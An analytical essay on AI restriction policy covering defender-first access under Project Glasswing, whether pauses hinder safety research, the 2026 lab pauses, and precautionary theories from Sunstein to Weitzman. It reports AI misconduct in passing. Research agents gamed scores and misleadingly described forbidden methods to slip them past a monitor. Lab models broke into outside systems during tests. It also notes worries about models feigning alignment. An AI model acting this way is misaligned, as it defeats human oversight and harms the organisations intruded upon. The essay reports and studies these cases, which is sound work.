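Compared with releasing a model to everyone, giving defenders first access seems to be a risk-superior option, one that lowers both dangers, because it delays attackers while letting defenders work. It also helps defenders more than keeping the model inside the company would, but it adds a risk of leaks. In June 2026 Anthropic, which had given access to about 50 partners, extended it to some 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each must meet Anthropic's security requirements, but the expansion gives spies many more possible targets.

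A thief might also want the partners' findings. In May Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the difficulty was now checking, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Attackers who obtained a list of these flaws could exploit any that had not been fixed.

Open-source software has had the most trouble, because the people who maintain it often have little time or money. By late May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some asked it to slow down, according to Techzine. The backlog then grew. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's public figures by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, which put the total at 37,966 findings on 2 November,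 with 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register.

That is about 0.6 per cent, but the low figure partly reflects that Anthropic had not yet checked or reported most of the findings. Maintainers had still fixed only about 4 per cent of the roughly 5,100 confirmed flaws it had reported to them. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 described no security flaw. Mosk's firms may have kept up because they have large security teams, and he expects that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, may become the main constraint.

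Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, has several times seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher then found independently. The team has decided to publish fixes more often.

A fix protects only the people who install it, and they now have far more to install. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, compared with about 100 in an average month of 2025. A security vendor's manager warns in Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) that installing fixes in a hurry is also risky. On 12 and 13 November about 80 per cent of Microsoft 365 customers lost service because of a bug in an update from July. Administrators can choose which flaws to fix first, because only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in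 2026 by mid-November were on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use.

Defenders also have little time. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would need the most advanced cyber tools, while about 200 organisations had access.

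Some of the companies without access could not have joined Glasswing, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese and Russian companies. Excluding them can hurt people in other countries. Mosk notes that attackers take over routers and cameras from Chinese makers such as Tenda and build them into large networks of infected devices. A family in Brazil with one of those routers gets no benefit from Glasswing, and attackers could use the router to attack a bank that does benefit.

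Independent researchers had no access either. Mosk finds that those who had specialised in the partners' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it once the programme began. But they reported about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese firms, so some of the benefit spread to companies outside the programme.

Access can also end suddenly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on AI and national cyber defence, warns that other countries' defences may come to depend on models that can be withdrawn. Anthropic has reported that an American export control directive suspended all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign water company that had planned its security around either model would have had no say in the decision.

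Several of these problems come from how the programme spent its money. Mosk records that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. If a government required a developer to give defenders early access before releasing a model, it could also require the developer to pay for people to check and fix what the model finds.

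## Does restricting AI hold back safety research?

Many people want to slow AI for the sake of safety research. According to the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in some realistic scenarios AI will kill or disempower all of humanity unless people hold back its development to give alignment research more time. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A restriction that slowed this research as much as the rest of AI development would gain nothing, and one that slowed it more would make people more likely to lose control of AI.

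Critics give three reasons to expect that restricting AI would hold back safety research. Researchers need capable models to study, progress may build up during a pause and then arrive all at once, and AI itself is starting to do safety research.

### Learning from the newest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people worried about AI would found a company to build it. They wanted to do safety research on frontier models because they thought smaller ones wouldn't be enough. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, is one of the safety methods that work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models.

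Supporters of restriction also rely on evidence from models that have been trained. Anthropic, for example, based its decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public on tests that nobody could have run before the model was trained.

Anthropic admitted that the argument has a drawback, because research meant to make AI safe can speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells access to its models. But its history shows that the argument is narrower than it first looks, because researchers can study a model that has been trained but not released. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to customers. Delaying a release holds back only outside researchers, and a developer can give them early access.

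The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that existing models would not be enough for safety research during a halt to new training. Engineers make complex things safe by noticing a fault, trying a correction and seeing whether it works. During a pause, she wrote, alignment researchers could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

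Belrose offered the years before 2020 as evidence. Until OpenAI launched GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thinks this work did very little good and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave.

Scott Alexander describes the replies to Belrose's essay in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his account of the online debate for which she wrote it. Daniel Filan objected that the best-known book of the period, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, got some things right and described something like the direction that alignment research later took. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes doubted that GPT-4's alignment was a solved problem, because a model might say pleasant things to people with power over it while having different goals, so its good behaviour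 would prove little.

Belrose's comparison with the years before 2020 is also a poor guide to what a pause would do, because researchers then had no capable models. During a pause they would have the best models built by then, and a later pause would leave them with better ones.

### Progress that piles up

Belrose worried even more about the end of a pause. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. If each new system is only a little stronger than the last, people can use well-tested older systems to help correct it. After a big jump, they may have no trusted system strong enough to help.

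A pause could cause such a jump through the hardware overhang that McAleese listed among the risks. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after 20. The effect would be much smaller for the pauses people usually propose. At the same rate, a dollar would buy about 15 per cent more after six months and about a third more after a year.

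Better chips are only one source of the jump, though. Companies would also have more chips, and researchers could keep finding better training methods with small models. Alexander expected a pause to slow that work only very slightly. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, warned that banning only large training runs might lead to much faster progress than no ban. He would have preferred a pause that also covered chip production. A commenter replied that a ten-year pause of that kind would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia.

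The overhang doesn't bring dangerous AI forward. Suppose developers who normally gain one level of capability a month stop for six months, then catch up completely in two. At the end of month 8 they are at level 8, as they would have been without the pause. Safety researchers have had six extra months with the models they started with, but only about a week, instead of a month, with each of the next eight levels. Whether they are worse off depends on how much more they could have learned from the later models. If the developers catch up only partly, the researchers also gain time overall.

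Governments could reduce the jump by ending a pause in stages, but Belrose doubted that they would. She expected a political fight over ending the pause, with rival countries catching up and pressure growing to lift it quickly. Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the debate, feared an indefinite pause, which would either collapse into a sudden jump or need increasingly harsh enforcement. Karnofsky wanted a series of small steps forward with a pause after each. Pacing resembles this because developers never stop completely, though ending a cap overnight would still release whatever had built up behind it.

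Belrose also argued that progress would be gradual if left alone, because each addition of compute improves a model by less than the one before. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI systems have since begun to help build their successors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly for this reason. If he is right, jumps can happen without a pause, and limiting automated AI research could protect the gradual progress that Belrose wanted.

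### AI as a safety researcher

Safety research is also short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If AI systems could do some of the work, a restriction that took those systems away would hold back safety research more than it would have in 2023.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, they had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct a small open-weight model.

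An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitoring agent checked the code, mainly to make sure it used no test data and copied nothing from a stronger model. The research agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests. All five agents could read one another's results. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving.

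Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The researchers multiplied together the shares of the gap closed on each test and took the root, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

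The best methods closed 82 per cent of the gap for deception. Across the ten behaviours, the figure ranged from 26 per cent for agreeing with false beliefs to 96 per cent for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the user wants. For every behaviour, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

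Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents found something better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so all day. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and luck inflates the best of many scores. The 28 people may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 they paid each person, so this division of work could be worthwhile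 even if good researchers with more time would do better.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to get a forbidden method past the monitor by describing it misleadingly. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers point out that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and a later model might try harder.

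In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten behaviours, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe.

All of this depends on having a test to improve against. Agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Some failures may also appear only when a model works alone for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where it is easier to see what works. They also did not check whether the gains survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier models go through.

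The research agents ran on a frontier model, but the models they corrected were mostly tiny. Several had about two or three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the largest in the main experiment had seven billion. So the study supports keeping access to existing strong models. It gives much less reason to build stronger ones quickly, although a stronger model would probably be a better researcher.

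### What a year or two would buy

Amodei argues that slowing AI would now help safety research because there are models capable enough to study. He writes that in 2023, people who wanted to slow AI could not explain what they would do with the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to prevent later dangers with trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

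People who were already worried about AI in 2023 disagreed about the models of that time. Karnofsky wrote that researchers could learn "a huge amount" about alignment from studying them. Amodei's reasoning could also justify delay at any date, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. In 2023, supporters of what Alexander calls a surgical pause tried to address this by proposing to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study, and then pause for slightly less time than rivals needed to catch up. Alexander pointed out that nobody may know when that moment has come, or how long rivals would need.

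Amodei thinks it has come because models now misbehave in the ways researchers feared. Anthropic's experience supports him. In 2026 its models accessed other organisations' systems during security tests, and Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added checks for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It could not easily have designed that exercise in 2023, when its models could not carry out an attack.

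Amodei's estimate of a year or two is less well supported. He gives no calculation, and none of the evidence so far shows how much research would be enough. One country would also struggle to gain that much time alone, because the American lead over China is probably less than a year. He accepts this and wants companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, which provides a little evidence about what developers do with extra time. OpenAI acted after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then decided case by case what could resume.

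OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them by attacking them, and expand monitoring. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI adds that it strengthened its alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer while continuing smaller ones to study how the models behaved. It restarted the big run on 28 August.

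Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the company also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company used that time to build a classifier, a program that flags bad behaviour, and designed it so that training would not teach a model to evade it. Most reinforcement learning has resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until people could review them by hand, and others had to wait for a better classifier.

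Both companies used the time for specific work, including some safety research, which counts against the claim that developers would waste a pause. But most of the work was security and monitoring, which engineers already knew how to do, and a few weeks of it is little evidence of whether researchers could solve deeper problems in a year.

The pauses also had drawbacks. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* quotes Anthropic saying that hardening its defences took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. When Anthropic suspended outside tests, it stopped a kind of safety research, since such tests are one way to learn what a model can do before its public release. Reuters reported on 31 August that these tests had resumed, but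 Gizmodo, covering the same announcement, said Anthropic had not specified when the suspension would end.

These pauses cannot show whether an overhang is dangerous, because neither company stopped all its research and, at Belrose's rate, the computing power a dollar buys rises by only about 1 per cent in two weeks. They also do not show how companies would behave under a law. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop, and they had strong reasons to use the time well because they were responding to accidents that had embarrassed them.

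### Which restrictions cost safety research

How a restriction affects safety research depends on which models researchers can use and whether the restriction also delays the danger. In an invented example, a dangerous model is 12 months away, and a safe model better than today's will arrive in six months. Each month, researchers do one unit of safety work without AI, two with today's models and four with the better one.

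| Course | Safety work before the dangerous model arrives |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 36 |
| Everyone stops training stronger models for a year, then resumes at the old pace | 18 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 60 |
| The same, but researchers also lose today's models for that year | 12 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 48 |
| Everyone stops for a year, then jumps straight to the dangerous model | 12 × 2 = 24 |
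| One country stops for a year, and a rival builds the dangerous model on schedule | 12 × 2 = 24 |

A halt delays the better research tools, but in the second row this does no harm, because the dangerous model is delayed by the same amount. Also taking away today's models loses a fifth of the work. Researchers end up worse off than with no restriction only in the last two rows, where the halt doesn't delay the dangerous model.

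A ban on all training would be especially harmful to safety research. Each of the roughly 1,600 methods in Anthropic's study involved training a model, so the study would have been illegal. The ban would also outlaw the ordinary work of correcting a fault in a model and checking the result. Belrose also feared that governments would make safety researchers seek approval for their experiments, as drug companies must for trials. An approval rule that covered small models would do much of the same damage as a ban.

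A limit on scaling, by contrast, could have almost no effect on this research. Each method trained for half an hour on one chip, so training in the main experiments took about 800 chip-hours, not counting the compute for running the agents and scoring the results. A rule that applied only to training runs larger than today's largest would not cover this work. Researchers could also keep using Opus 4.8 or its successors.

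Limits on automated AI research are harder to write. The agents proposed a method, trained a model, checked its score and tried again. If the tests measured programming ability instead of honesty, the same process would be research into making AI more capable. Some methods also serve both safety and capability. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them better behaved and commercially successful, and Anthropic defends it as safety research. Belrose calls safety and capability work "almost inseparable".

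A regulator could avoid some of these disputes by limiting the size of the models the agents may train, or the compute they may use, whatever the purpose of the research. Small-scale safety work could then continue without permission. A general cap on research compute would also let each company decide what to cut, but a company in a race might cut safety research first. The rule could prevent that by reserving some of the compute for safety, but officials would then have to decide what counts as safety research.

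A limit on scaling delays research that requires larger models, including research on the failures that Anthropic expected to appear near human-level ability. But nobody faces those failures while every developer keeps to the limit. The delay would matter most if someone broke the limit and built a larger model before anyone had studied one.

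## The exception for catastrophe

A government can weigh a shorter lead, slower security fixes or some lost research against the danger it wants to reduce, but this is much harder when the danger is the death of millions of people and nobody can say how likely it is. Some of the best-known critics of precaution, including Wildavsky, make an exception for such cases. People can ban a bad pesticide after learning of its harm, but they can't learn from an extinction because nobody would be left. Sunstein has spent about twenty years trying to define when this exception applies and has revised his wording several times.

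### Sunstein's versions

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He thought regulators facing such a risk might do best to follow maximin. His example was global warming, because scientists could not say how likely the worst scenarios were. The principle is much narrower than the strong precautionary principle. It wouldn't apply to arsenic in drinking water, for example, because even the highest estimate of deaths was far from catastrophic.

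A year later he relaxed the condition about probabilities. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) recommends precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible, and the absence of probabilities is only one of its three reasons. Another is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 100 million deaths has the same expected toll as the certain destruction of a city of 100,000, but a parliament would probably not treat the two alike. The third is that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. These two reasons concern misjudged expected losses and poor political incentives, so they support doing cost-benefit analysis properly more than they support going beyond it.

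Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, added a separate principle for harm that nobody can undo. If regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Suppose a dam would be worth 10, but there is a one-in-five chance that the valley holds the last members of a species, which would make the dam worth −30. Building now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting a year for a survey that costs 1 and shows whether the species is there has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, because the dam would be built only if the species is absent.

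This principle calls for delay and study, so it helps only if the regulator can learn something by waiting. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a drug reaches the market.

Sunstein's *Maximin*, published in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 2020, is less favorable to the rule. He says that maximin is generally not a good idea for regulators because it is likely to make people worse off. In a 2019 draft, he called it "a terrible idea". Covid-19 appeared between the two versions, and the published one adds pandemics to the problems that might draw regulators to maximin.

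Sunstein still finds maximin attractive under any of four conditions. The first two are that the worst cases are very bad and fairly likely, or that they are very unlikely but so bad that eliminating them may still be worthwhile. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour precaution in both cases, so maximin adds little. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", which means that very bad outcomes are more probable than usual. Here Sunstein sees a difficulty if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would give up very large gains. A new technology might bring what he calls a miracle, an extraordinarily high payoff of low or unknown probability. Anyone who gives special weight to a disaster of unknown probability has to explain why a cure of unknown probability should not get special weight too.

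*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) focuses on cases where probabilities are missing. Sunstein starts from Gardiner's narrower principle. He describes his concluding paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

### Gardiner's three conditions

Gardiner (2006) asks his reader to choose between two options. With the first, she will either receive $100 or be shot, and with the second, she will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If she knows nothing about the probabilities, the second option seems obviously better, and maximin recommends it. If she knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, she might reasonably choose the first.

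He took his conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice:

1. The person choosing has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. She cares little for anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to a high degree. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

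Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, and the damage might be catastrophic. The condition about gains is the hardest to defend, but he argued that the cost of stabilising emissions was large in absolute terms but manageable for the world economy, especially compared with what climate change might cost.

He also required that the threat be realistic, so that people don't have to take precautions against every disaster someone can imagine. The philosopher Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement", while Carter and Peterson call it a "de minimis requirement", after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Like the threshold that Sandin and colleagues proposed, it requires people to judge only whether a threat is credible, not whether its chance is 1 per cent or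 20.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, denies that his principle captures people's intuitions about precaution. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation that it claims capture them better, and it argues that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. This is a problem for Gardiner, who hopes to find a core to all precaution. It matters less to Sunstein, who needs only some cases where maximin is reasonable.

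### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections. The first is that the argument is trivial, because people obviously should remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they can do so while giving up almost nothing. Sunstein largely accepts this, since serious policy disputes arise because precautions require large sacrifices. If a country followed maximin strictly on climate change, it would spend so much that energy prices would probably rise and many people would become poorer. If it tried to eliminate the worst case for every pandemic, it might have to keep people at home indefinitely. The useful question is therefore whether to follow maximin when Rawls's second condition fails, and Sunstein thinks the answer is far from obvious.

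Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 per cent chance of something terrible. The other has a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Someone who follows maximin must choose the second, which seems mad. Sunstein replies that the example depends on probabilities, which people don't have under Knightian uncertainty. But he concedes that a version of the objection works when people know something about the range of a probability. If the chance of a terrible outcome is known to be between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, a rule that ignores how small that chance is could be very wasteful.

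Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they gave every event a numerical probability, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. He imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. We can learn something about a person from her willingness to play, but not what proportion of the balls are blue. He thinks much the same is true of long-run forecasts about artificial intelligence.

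He is right that a choice can't create knowledge. Still, a regulator who permits a dangerous activity acts as if its risk were low enough, and Friedman's followers could fairly ask her how low.

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to the argument for maximin is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually put bounds on the probability of a disaster, perhaps above 1 per cent and below 5. He calls this bounded uncertainty and accepts that it is the usual situation. If so, the argument applies only to exotic cases, though he adds that people face some of them now.

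### The break-even test

Bounded uncertainty often leaves a regulator enough information to decide. In break-even analysis, she works out how large a measure's benefits must be to justify its costs, then checks whether the plausible range lies above that point. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and would bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The true figure is unknown, but even the lowest one justifies the rule. The same test can count against a restriction. If a new technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

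A regulator can also apply the test to the chance of a catastrophe:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

A precaution that costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 trillion breaks even if the chance of that loss is 1 per cent. If experts agree only that the chance is between 2 and 30 per cent, a policymaker should adopt the precaution. If their range is 0.1 to 30 per cent, comparing it with the break-even point doesn't settle the question, and she would need to narrow the range or find a cheaper precaution.

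The test also fails if both the costs and the benefits of a technology could be anything from zero to $900 billion. One response is to treat every outcome as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, since someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal. The result also depends on how the outcomes are divided up. The chance of disaster is a half if the list is "disaster" and "no disaster", but a quarter if the list is "disaster", "no disaster", "small benefit" and "large benefit".

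### What maximin gives up

Without probabilities, Sunstein thinks a regulator should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what she would lose by following maximin. He compares two options:

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −5 |
| Second | 15 | −6 |

A person who follows maximin chooses the first option, whose worst outcome is −5 rather than −6 and whose best outcome is 10 rather than 15. Sunstein thinks this choice is hardly required if 15 is much better than 10 and she is nearly indifferent between −5 and −6. Maximin is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

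The figures can't represent everything that matters in the life-and-death case, because a death would then matter less than the difference between the two best outcomes. If the points measure how much each outcome matters, the second option has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a good outcome is above one in six. Choosing it therefore requires very little optimism, whereas choosing a bold option that might end in disaster requires near-certainty that it will go well.

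Sunstein describes a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Someone who follows maximin would ban it to avoid the loss. Sunstein would be inclined to allow it. When the downsides are about equal and one upside is immeasurably better, he suggests maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

This method is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It works only if the regulator can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas maximin requires only that she rank them. Sometimes she can't estimate the difference, for example when comparing the deaths from a pandemic with the damage from huge spending to control it.

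Sunstein also argues that maximin can fail when a society faces many hazards at once. A society might face 20 hazards that could be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and 20 others that are merely very bad, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it might spend everything it has on the first one or two possible catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain to occur.

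Sunstein ends up recommending maximin mainly when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and the precaution doesn't cause extremely large losses. For harder cases he offers no rule and says that someone has to use judgement. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he accepts that people may then take too many precautions. This is a large concession, because *The Paralyzing Principle* argued against strong versions of the precautionary principle.

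### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, the philosopher Rupert Read and their colleagues defend strong precaution, but only for a narrow class of dangers. They apply it to actions suspected of risking severe harm to health or the environment worldwide, and they require scientific near-certainty that such an action is safe. The danger must have fat tails and be able to spread through a whole system.

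Their reason comes from the mathematics of gambling. A gambler who loses all his money can't play again, so a small chance of ruin matters much more if he takes it repeatedly. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of survival is 99.9 per cent for one exposure, about 90 per cent for 100 and about 37 per cent for 1,000. His earlier winnings don't help him once he is ruined. *Precautionary Principle*, a web page from the New England Complex Systems Institute, where two of the co-authors worked, therefore treats ruin as an infinite harm that no benefit can outweigh, however large or likely.

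If a critic objects that some gambles happen only once, Taleb and his co-authors can reply that a society that accepts every small chance of ruin, because each is small, will accept many of them. This is a good reason to worry about the total. But treating ruin as an infinite loss makes it impossible to compare the options, as it does in Kaivanto's formula, because every option, including caution, leaves some chance of ruin. A society that wants to avoid ruin has to choose the option that makes it least likely, which requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

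Taleb and his co-authors recommended severe limits on genetically modified crops but not on nuclear power, because they considered the harm from reactors more limited and better understood. Parrott Lab, at the University of Georgia, replied that their premise about crops ignores biology. According to the lab, Taleb's group assumes that modified genes will spread to other crops and make one variety so popular that farmers plant it everywhere, until a disease destroys it and humanity starves. The dispute is about whether this threat is realistic, which the calculation of survival can't settle. Sunstein says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples for maximin, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

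Read says in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that the usual criticisms of precaution don't apply when the threatened harm could be indefinitely bad. That is true of the complaint that strong precaution would ban trivial risks, but Sunstein's proof still applies if the precaution itself might cause indefinitely bad harm.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on fat tails

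In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman tried to show why ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down even if no single outcome has an infinite cost. Scientists have limited data, so they are unsure how much the climate will warm and how unsure they should be. When they allow for this, the probability of extreme warming falls more slowly than it would on a normal bell curve. An extra unit of income is also worth more to people as they get poorer.

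Suppose the value of an extra unit of consumption rises a hundredfold each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level, a common assumption in economics. The probabilities below are invented.

| Consumption falls to | Value of one extra unit | Chance with a fat tail | Value × chance | Chance with a thin tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
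| A hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| A thousandth | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 |

With the thin tail, each row adds much less than the one before, so the total stays close to 1. With the fat tail, each row adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. People should then be willing to give up almost anything today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He didn't think people should spend everything on climate policy, and he noted that an analyst could avoid the infinity by capping the value of survival. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to choose.

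William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay enormous sums to remove even a minute chance of losing everything, but their behaviour towards dangers such as asteroids suggests that they would not. When he ran his own model with extreme assumptions, economic catastrophe occurred only when several things went wrong together, including a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and a long failure of governments to act.

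Nordhaus's reply is a strong objection to Weitzman's infinite result, but part of it depends on people having time to notice the danger and change course. That is plausible for warming over a century but less so for a catastrophe that arrives quickly. Weitzman's weaker claim still holds, since the worst few per cent of outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when the total is finite. An analyst who leaves out those outcomes because she can't estimate them well may get the answer badly wrong.

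### Tests for the exception

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a danger should pass the following tests before anyone claims the exception for it:

1. Its worst outcome is far worse than the other outcomes at stake, and people could not recover from it.
2. It is realistic, so its supporters can describe a credible way for it to happen.
3. Nobody has reliable probabilities for it, and a break-even test on the range people can defend doesn't settle the matter.
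4. Waiting for better evidence would be imprudent, because the harm might come first.
5. The precaution would make the worst outcome less likely, and its cost, including any benefits it gives up, is small compared with that outcome.
6. The precaution doesn't carry a catastrophe of its own. If it does, neither option is safe, and someone who follows maximin has to compare the two catastrophes. If they are equally bad, maximin gives her no reason to prefer the precaution.

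## Does advanced AI qualify for the exception?

People who want an exception for AI usually have loss of control in mind. The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI is exactly the kind of technology that calls for maximin. Sunstein comes close to agreeing, but he also gives one of the best reasons to disagree. AI does fairly well on most of the tests for the exception but badly on the one about cost.

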